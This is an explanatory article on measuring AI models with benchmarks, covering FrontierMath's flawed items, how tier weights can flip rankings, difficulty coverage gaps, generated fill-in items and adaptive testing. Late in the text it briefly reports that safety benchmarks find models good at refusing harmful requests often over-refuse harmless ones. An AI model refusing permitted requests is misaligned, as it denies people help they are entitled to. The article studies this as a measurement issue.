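For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher randomly chose ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model on each one another 100 times, for a total of 132 attempts per problem. GPT-5 still solved none of them, which could mean that the problems were too hard or that their answer keys were wrong.

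Unsolvable tasks also distort scores more as models improve. If 14 percent of a tier is unsolvable, a model that can solve 5 percent of the remaining problems scores 4.3 percent, and hardly anyone would notice the 0.7-point difference. A model that can solve all the remaining problems scores 86 percent, which is 14 points too low.

Correcting a benchmark also makes old and new scores no longer comparable. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. If it failed all seven of the problems that were later removed, and would have solved all 12 of the corrected ones only after they were fixed, its score on the revised tier would be 30 out of 41, or 73 percent. Those assumptions are extreme, but the revision could still account for a sizeable part of the jump from 38 percent to the later scores of 73 to 98 percent.

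A correct problem can still be easier than its author intended. In one run, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known of the preprint. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that models had usually looked for numerical shortcuts but that GPT-6 Astra's solution was fairly close to his own.

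### When the weights decide the winner

Anyone who combines tiers into one score has to decide how much each tier counts. Suppose a benchmark has 120 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard items. The tiers could be weighted by size, at 60, 30 and 10 percent, or equally.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Weighted by size | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 10% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| B | 85% | 60% | 25% | 71.5% | 56.7% |

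Model A scores 10 points higher than Model B on the easy tier and 15 points lower on the hard tier. With these same results, A leads by 4.5 points on one average and trails by 1.7 on the other because the two averages weight the tiers differently. A leads whenever the easy tier has more than 1.5 times the weight of the hard tier.

The standard error of a weighted score is

√(Σ wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ)

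where wₖ is the weight of tier k, pₖ is the model's pass rate on it and nₖ is its number of items. For the average weighted by size, the formula gives 2.3 points for A and 2.9 for B, and the standard error of the gap is 3.7. For the equally weighted average, the errors are 3.1 and 4.0, and the standard error of the gap is 5.1. Neither lead comes close to 1.96 standard errors.

Weighting the tiers equally is less precise because each hard item then counts six times as much as an easy one. The 20 hard items make up a tenth of the benchmark but contribute about 60 percent of the variance of the gap. Giving a small hard tier more weight also makes the result depend more on luck and on any faulty items in that tier.

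With 100 times as many items and the same pass rates, A would still lead on one average and B on the other, and both leads would be statistically clear. Choosing the weights means deciding which tasks matter. A company whose work is mostly routine has a good reason to prefer A, and a laboratory looking for help with its hardest problems may prefer B. Publishing the three tier scores separately leaves that choice to the reader.

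The same choice of weighting affects how much progress appears on FrontierMath. On the revised Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 24.4 points. Tier 4 has 41 of the 326 private problems, so if every problem counts equally, that lead adds 3.1 points to the difference in overall scores. If Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 each count for half, it adds 12.2 points.

### A score as an average over difficulty

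*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* extends this reasoning from a few tiers to a continuous scale. Each item has a difficulty z between 0 and 1, and s(z) is a model's chance of solving items of that difficulty. The benchmark score is the average of s(z) over the items:

score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ))/n

Each of a benchmark's n items has a weight of 1/n in the score, so a difficulty range influences the score in proportion to the number of items in it. The designer therefore weights the difficulty ranges by choosing how many items to put in each, even without intending to. If 80 percent of the questions are easy, easy questions get 80 percent of the weight.

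The researchers compare this distribution with a target distribution, the mix of difficulties that the user cares about. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, W, which is how far along the scale the benchmark's items would have to move, on average, to match the target.

Their first theorem limits the harm a mismatch can do. Let Δ(z) be the difference between two models' chances of success at difficulty z, and suppose that Δ never changes by more than L per unit of difficulty. Then

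|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target| ≤ L × W

If the gap under the target is larger than L × W, the benchmark must put the two models in the right order.

In the example of models A and B, suppose the easy, medium and hard tiers are at difficulties 0, 0.5 and 1, and the target is equal weights. Matching the target requires moving 26.7 percent of the weight from easy to medium and 23.3 percent from medium to hard, each over a distance of 0.5, so W is 0.25. B's lead over A is −10 points on the easy tier, 0 on the medium tier and 15 on the hard tier. The steepest change is 15 points over a distance of 0.5, so L is 30 points per unit of difficulty, and the bound is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 points. B leads by 1.7 points with equal weights, but A leads by 4.5 with the original weights, so the order flips and the actual distortion is 6.2 points. The theorem does not rule out this flip, because 1.7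 is less than 7.5.

Moving one item a distance d along the scale can change Δ at that item by at most L × d, so the average change over all the items can't exceed L times the average distance moved.

The bound is less useful in practice, because nobody knows L in advance. Estimating it requires both models' results at each level of difficulty, and with those results it would be simpler to calculate the reweighted score directly. The bound also describes true success rates. A second version of the theorem allows for chance, but this adds 19 points to the 7.5 for the example's 200 items, with one attempt each and 95 percent confidence.

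If users have no particular mix in mind, the researchers recommend a uniform target, which weights every part of the scale equally. Suppose two models differ by an average of 5 points over the whole scale, but the difference could be concentrated anywhere. Only the uniform distribution preserves at least 5 points in every case. Any other weighting gives too little weight to some part of the scale, so the measured difference would fall below 5 points if most of it lay there. The researchers present the uniform target as a neutral default and don't claim that it is best for every purpose.

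### Improvements that fall between the items

A coverage gap is a stretch of the difficulty scale on which a benchmark has no items. The paper's main theorem about gaps concerns a model that improves on only part of the scale, for example because extra training helped it with moderately difficult problems. A researcher runs the benchmark several times before and after the training and tests for a difference. G is the width of the benchmark's largest gap.

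- If the improved stretch is no wider than G, then in the worst case no test can detect the improvement better than chance, however often the researcher repeats the benchmark.
- If the stretch is wider than G, the chance of detecting the improvement approaches 100 percent as the number of runs grows.

If a model improves only on a stretch of difficulty no wider than the gap between items, that stretch can fit inside the gap, leaving the model's chance of success on every item unchanged. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will then report the real improvement only 5 percent of the time. A wider stretch always covers at least one item, and enough runs will reveal the change on that item.

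If training raises a model's chance of answering one item correctly from 50 to 60 percent, a researcher needs nearly 400 runs before training and nearly 400 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. This assumes the researcher already knows which item to watch.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* examined 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and other fields to find out how common gaps are. The researchers ran 12 models of very different sizes up to 32 times on each item, except on benchmarks that test agents, where they used published results. They estimated each item's difficulty with the one-parameter model of item response theory, then rescaled the difficulties on each benchmark to run from 0 to 1.

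Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 with a uniform spread, so their items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. Eight had at least one gap of 0.10 or more. On the AIME mathematics contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the five largest gaps together covered about half the scale.

For comparison, the last column of the next table shows how large the largest gap would be, on average, if the same number of items were scattered at random over the scale.

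| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap | Five largest gaps | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 | 0.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 | 0.14 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 | 0.03 |
| BBH, 5 objects (logic puzzles) | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.332 | 0.02 |
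| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 | 0.01 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 | 0.002 |

The AIME gaps are roughly what 30 randomly placed items would produce. By chance alone, the five largest gaps would add up to about 0.46. So the spread of the contest's problems is not unusual, and the gaps come mostly from having only 30 of them. The researchers reply that a gap due to chance is still a gap, which is true for anyone who uses AIME to follow a model's training.

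The largest gaps in HumanEval and the BBH puzzles, by contrast, are about five times the chance value, so their items must be bunched in some parts of the scale and sparse in others. ScienceQA has the worst mismatch in the study even though it has the most items. Adding questions of the same kind makes a score more precise but does not change which difficulties it mostly measures.

METR's time-horizon tasks had similarly thin coverage at the top of their range, with only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

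### Filling the gaps with rewritten items

The same researchers developed BenchFill, a method for creating an item of a chosen difficulty. It aims at the middle of a gap and works as follows:

1. The program picks four existing items whose difficulty is closest to the target.
2. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of them into four new versions, with other nearby items and their difficulties as a guide.
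3. The models from the original study attempt the new versions. Their abilities stay fixed at the earlier estimates, so the only thing left to estimate is the difficulty of the new item.
4. Items whose answers another model, GPT-5.4, accepts as correct go back into the pool, and the next round starts from whichever items are now closest to the target.

After at most eight rounds, or 128 candidates, the program selects the valid item closest to the target, and human experts review it.

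The researchers tried this on eight benchmarks, with three new items for each. The combined width of the three largest gaps fell by 21 to 39 percent, averaging 33 percent. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35 percent, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18 percent. They also made larger versions of four mathematics contests, expanding AIME 2024, for example, from 30 items to 50.

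The chosen items probably match the target difficulty less closely than their estimates suggest. Each estimate contains some chance error, and choosing the closest of up to 128 estimates favours items whose errors happen to bring their estimates nearer the target. The same selection effect distorts tiers based on a single run of one model, and retesting the chosen items would show how large it is. Rewritten items may also resemble their originals so closely that a model tends to solve both or neither, in which case 20 extra items would add less precision than 20 independently written ones.

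Narrower gaps are also an indirect measure of success. Stronger evidence would be a training run in which the filled benchmark showed a real improvement that the original did not.

### Whether coverage gaps matter in practice

The theorem about gaps describes a worst case. An improvement goes unnoticed only if it stops exactly where the items on either side of the gap begin. That can't happen under the one-parameter model the researchers used to place the items on the scale, because in that model a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item.

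Suppose the easiest and hardest AIME problems are 10 units of ability apart. The largest gap in difficulty on AIME 2024 would then be 1.8 units wide. If a model's ability rose by one unit, from half a unit below the middle of that gap to half a unit above it, its chance of solving a problem in the middle would rise by 24 percentage points. Its chance of solving each of the problems at the edges would rise by 20 points. AIME 2024 has no problem in the middle of the gap, but the problems at the edges would still show most of the improvement.

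The researchers could reply that their theorem doesn't rely on the one-parameter model and that real improvements may well be local. That is fair for the theorem, but it weakens the measurements. If models often improve only on a narrow band of difficulty, the one-parameter model describes them badly, and the widths of the gaps depend on it. Without it, researchers could still rank the items by difficulty, but a ranking doesn't determine how far apart neighbouring items are.

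Local improvements may also depend more on topic than on difficulty. A model that has become better at combinatorics will do better on combinatorics problems at several difficulty levels. A benchmark with items at every level could still miss the change if none of them involved combinatorics.

The uniform target also has a weakness, because whether items are evenly spread depends on how the scale is drawn. Ten items with difficulties 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 are perfectly even when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with gaps of 0.11. Adding one very hard item with a difficulty of 19 raises the largest gap to 0.53, although the new benchmark can detect everything the old one could. Rescaling also makes it risky to compare benchmarks, since a gap of 0.1 on an easy test may cover a much smaller range of ability than the same gap on a test with extreme items at both ends.

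Stretching the difficulty scale has similar effects, and no test result can rule out a stretched scale. If researchers replaced each item's difficulty with its rank, every benchmark without ties would have a perfectly uniform spread. However the scale is stretched, an improvement that lies entirely between two neighbouring items remains invisible, but the width of the gap and the distance from a uniform spread can change.

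Gaps distort results more when they are several units of ability wide, and FrontierMath may have such a gap just above Tier 4. Epoch AI has added a separate set of unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none.

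Astra thus scores near the ceiling on one set and near the floor on the other. If all the problems within each set were equally hard, the one-parameter model would put the two sets about 7 units apart. A model one unit stronger than Astra would then solve, on average, less than one extra problem on Tier 4 and about three extra Erdős problems. On problems halfway between the two sets, it would solve about 75 percent, compared with about 50 percent for Astra. The 7-unit figure is very rough because the two sets differ in format and budget, and a formal proof demands more than a correct answer. But a set of problems between them in difficulty would probably separate the strongest models better than additional problems in either set.

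## Adaptive tests as an alternative to fixed tiers

An adaptive test chooses items for each model instead of giving every model the same tiers. A program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, picks the most informative item for that ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. The program soon stops giving easy items to strong models and hard items to weak ones, so neither group spends much of the test near the ceiling or the floor. Psychologists developed this method, called computerized adaptive testing, for human test-takers.

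### An example with five items

The program needs an item bank, a collection of items whose difficulties researchers have already estimated from other models' results. Suppose that the bank has several items at every half unit of difficulty from −4 to 4 and that the one-parameter model holds. The most informative item is then the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

It also needs a starting assumption, for example that abilities are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Without one, a single correct answer would push the estimate to infinity. After each answer, the program finds the ability θ that satisfies

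Σ(u − p) = θ/4

where u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, p is the predicted chance of a pass, and 4 is the square of the assumed standard deviation. If the model passes a first item of difficulty 0, the equation is 1 − σ(θ) = θ/4, which gives 1.04.

| Item | Difficulty | Result | New estimate of ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Pass | 1.80 | 1.31 |
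| 3 | 2.0 | Fail | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Pass | 1.78 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2.0 | Fail | 1.45 | 0.86 |

The next item would have a difficulty of 1.5. Each answer moves the estimate less than the one before. Five items are still far too few to be useful, because the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.1. About 40 to 46 perfectly matched items would be as precise as the earlier 100-item test with three tiers, for any ability from −3 to 3. A real test would need a few more, because the first items are often too easy or too hard.

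When items differ in discrimination, the most informative item isn't always the one whose difficulty is closest to the model's ability. An item with a discrimination of 2 that is one unit too hard provides 0.42 units of information, while a perfectly matched item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of items. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead stop when the standard error is small enough, after at least 30 items and at most 500. They needed 30 to 89 items on each of five benchmarks. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 of the 5,600 items differed from whole-bank estimates by 0.16 on average. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a rule that stops once the difference between models is clear, and this took 32 percent fewer items than a fixed-length adaptive test. Such rules reduce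 the number of items most when models are far apart in ability, and only slightly when they are close.

### Following a model through its training

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applies adaptive testing to models that are still in training. A model starts with almost no ability and may end up quite capable, so no small fixed set of items suits it at every stage of training.

The researchers built item banks from six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each, using the results of 102 language models. Then they tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points during training, always choosing the item that was most informative at the model's current estimated ability.

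They compared this method with two simpler ones. The first scores a random set of items by the percentage correct. The second also uses random items but converts the answers into an ability estimate, which separates the benefit of the estimate from the benefit of choosing items. The researchers used three measures:

- Validity is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same skill.
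- Variance is the sum of all the ups and downs in a model's score during training, divided by its overall change.
- Saturation is the rank correlation between a model's score and how far it is through training. A correlation near 1 means the score keeps rising.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (lower is better) | Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
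| | Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variance (lower is better) | Random items, percentage correct | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, ability estimate | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Adaptive | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Saturation (higher is better) | Random items, percentage correct | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| | Random items, ability estimate | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
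| | Adaptive | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Most of the gain in validity comes from estimating ability, and with 500 items the choice of items hardly affects validity. Choosing items adaptively mainly reduces the variance, which even with 500 items is less than half as large as it is without adaptive selection.

The researchers also tested fixed subsets from earlier projects. The best of these, metabench, averages 143 items per benchmark. Its validity was about as good as that of an adaptive test of the same length (8.7 against 8.6), but its variance was much higher (17.9 against 5.5). A well-chosen fixed test can therefore rank models about as well as an adaptive one, but it is worse for tracking one model's progress.

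Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and adaptive sets contained 0.01. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the program rarely picks them.

OLMo2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off during the last 30 percent of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising. This is good evidence that adaptive testing can delay saturation, but only while the question bank still has questions hard enough for the model. The models in this experiment had at most 65 billion parameters and were much weaker than today's leading models.

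### Making new items when the scale runs out

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation for models that are too strong or too weak for the existing item bank. The method looks for items that a model passes about half the time. It covers four categories: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious, following instructions with constraints, and sticking to a correct answer under pressure from the user.

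To build a difficulty scale for each category, the researchers had nine open-weight models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, attempt every item 40 times. They kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it 20 to 80 percent of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per category. A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test on these items. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a program makes new items for it:

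1. The program combines a basic request with up to three modifiers that make it harder. A writing task might gain a length limit, for example.
2. The new model attempts the item several times.
3. If the model nearly always passes, the program tends to use more modifiers next time, and if it nearly always fails, fewer. It keeps items with pass rates near 50 percent.
4. The nine reference models attempt the kept items, and their results place the items on the existing scale.

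Like this method, BenchFill makes items of a chosen difficulty, but to fill gaps in a benchmark rather than to match the level of one model.

To test the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each of the nine reference models. According to the fitted scale, the model's average chance of passing the items the search found was between 40 and 60 percent in 29 of 36 combinations of model and category. Stronger models also received harder items. In the worst case, the average chance of passing was 83 percent, so the search sometimes stopped at items well below the model's limit.

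They then tested five models from other families. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and category, the new model was outside the reference range, even though none of the five had more than 14 billion parameters. The researchers completed the extra step for six of the seven. Before that step, ability estimates from the short adaptive test and the full item set differed by 0.68 units on average. Afterwards, they differed by 0.31. Some of that improvement is automatic, because both later estimates include the same new items.

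New, harder items can extend the scale only so far, because the reference models have to pass them occasionally. In one category, Falcon-H1R-7B had an ability of about 3.3, while the best reference model was at 1.05. That reference model should pass an item of difficulty 3.3 about 10 percent of the time, or four times in 40 attempts, which is enough for a rough estimate. It would pass an item five units above its own ability only about once in 150 attempts. Measuring much stronger models would therefore require stronger reference models.

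### The case for giving everyone the same tasks

A fixed-tier score is easy to interpret because it is the share of problems the model solved, such as 12 of 30 hard ones. A well-run adaptive test gives every model a pass rate near 50 percent, so the raw score barely distinguishes between models. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) shows how misleading that raw score can be. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the pass rate on five random tasks missed an agent's full score by 16.4 points on average, and using 20 random tasks cut the error to 7.3 points. When the tasks were chosen adaptively, the error rose from 12.4 points with five tasks to 13.2 with 20.

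Anyone who uses the results of an adaptive test therefore has to trust the statistical model behind them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that classical ways of fitting this model can become too slow for AI benchmarks, which usually have far more items and fewer test-takers than human exams. Faster methods can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few AI models or their abilities are unevenly spread.

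Fixed tests are also more practical in some ways. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, that adaptive tests take longer because the choice of each item depends on earlier answers, while a fixed set can run all at once. Giving models different items also makes results harder to compare and reproduce, and largely removes the advantage of comparing two models item by item.

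The advantage of adaptive testing can disappear in longer tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used short tests to predict full scores on their eight safety benchmarks. With ten items, adaptive selection had 18 to 34 percent less error than random selection on three of the benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight. One likely reason is that an adaptive test concentrates on one part of the benchmark, so it represents the whole less well than a random sample does.

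Tiers can also shorten a test, though by less than a fully adaptive test, and they don't require an elaborate item bank. A tester could give every model the medium tier, then give the hard tier to those that did well and the easy tier to the rest. In the earlier example with tiers at −3, 0 and 3, a model with an ability of 3 would skip the 34 easy items and lose less than 1 percent of the information. A model with an ability of 0 would lose about 13 percent. All models given the same tier would still get the same tasks.

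### Old difficulties and new models

An adaptive test relies on item difficulties estimated from earlier models, and these may not hold for later ones. Suppose half of a bank's items are about programming and half about law, and a new training method makes the programming items two units easier for new models. A new model might then have an ability of 3 on the programming items and 1 on the legal ones. The test would report an ability near 3 if it happened to select mostly programming items, and near 1 if it selected mostly legal ones. The standard error could be small in both cases, because it is calculated as if the estimated difficulties were correct.

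Fixed tiers become outdated too, but an outdated label doesn't change a model's pass rate on the tasks. Evidence is mixed on how quickly difficulty estimates go out of date. Li and colleagues fitted theirs to more than 3,000 models and found that they carried over reasonably well to newer models and unfamiliar model families. Ling and colleagues warn that after models improve a lot, choosing tasks at random can work as well as choosing them based on old results.

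The programming and law example also shows the problem with describing a model by a single ability score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47 percent of the variation in models' abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77 percent. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. An adaptive test that measures both with one ability score could give the same result to a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little.

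Designers can run a separate adaptive test for each skill or require a minimum number of items from each subject, though both reduce the savings from adaptive testing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that estimating one ability per benchmark worked better than estimating a single ability for all six benchmarks or fitting models with several abilities. Tiers can mix subjects too, but a fixed set of tasks makes it easy to publish separate scores by subject.

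### Expensive agent tasks

Adaptive testing would save the most money on agent benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with tools. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that evaluating agents on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, and that one run of GAIA cost up to $2,829. But these benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so an adaptive test has fewer to choose from.

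Adaptive testing can still help. Johnson and Helm used item response theory to predict agents' full scores from 20 tasks. Choosing those tasks adaptively rather than at random reduced the average error from 4.8 points to 3.4 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 5.2 to 3.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These errors are small enough to place an agent roughly, but too large to rank leading agents a point or two apart. Johnson and Helm also compared records of how agents worked, not just whether they succeeded. This reduced the error from 12.7 points to 8.1 with one random task from SWE-bench Verified, but made no difference with 20 adaptive tasks.

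Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, start the test with a predicted ability instead of a neutral guess. They calculate it by adding the estimated abilities of the language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The prediction was as accurate as a test with about ten randomly chosen tasks, but by about 40 tasks their adaptive and random methods had converged. The prediction requires earlier results for both the language model and the scaffold, so it isn't available for an entirely new model.

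Making new items the way Wang and colleagues do would be very expensive for agent benchmarks. Placing 50 new items on the scale takes 18,000 attempts, because each of nine reference models attempts every item 40 times. At $3.26 per attempt, the median cost Ndzomga gives for a SWE-bench Verified task, that would be nearly $59,000.

Ndzomga recommends a simpler, fixed alternative, keeping only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts solved. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks on seven benchmarks. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.82 for random subsets of the same size. Choosing only the hardest tasks gave 0.64, because most agents failed nearly all of them. The filter is in effect a single medium tier, with the same weaknesses as other tiers. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a scientific programming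 benchmark, were suitable, and a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy.

### When the bank has no item hard enough

An adaptive test can only choose from the items in its bank. Suppose the hardest items have a difficulty of 3 and a model has an ability of 6. The program will correctly choose the hardest items, but each provides only 0.045 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a well-matched item. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take 246 of these items, instead of 45 well-matched ones.

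The difficulty estimates are also unreliable for the hardest items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* explains that items no earlier model solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach those items, but the estimates don't distinguish the ones slightly too hard for it from the ones far beyond it. The paper therefore recommends updating the estimates regularly with results from new models.

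An adaptive version of FrontierMath would have the same problem, because it would soon send GPT-6 Astra to Tier 4, which the model has almost completely solved. Wang and colleagues can make an instruction harder by adding another constraint, but Tier 4 problems take much longer to write, and an adaptive test of stronger models would need many even harder ones.
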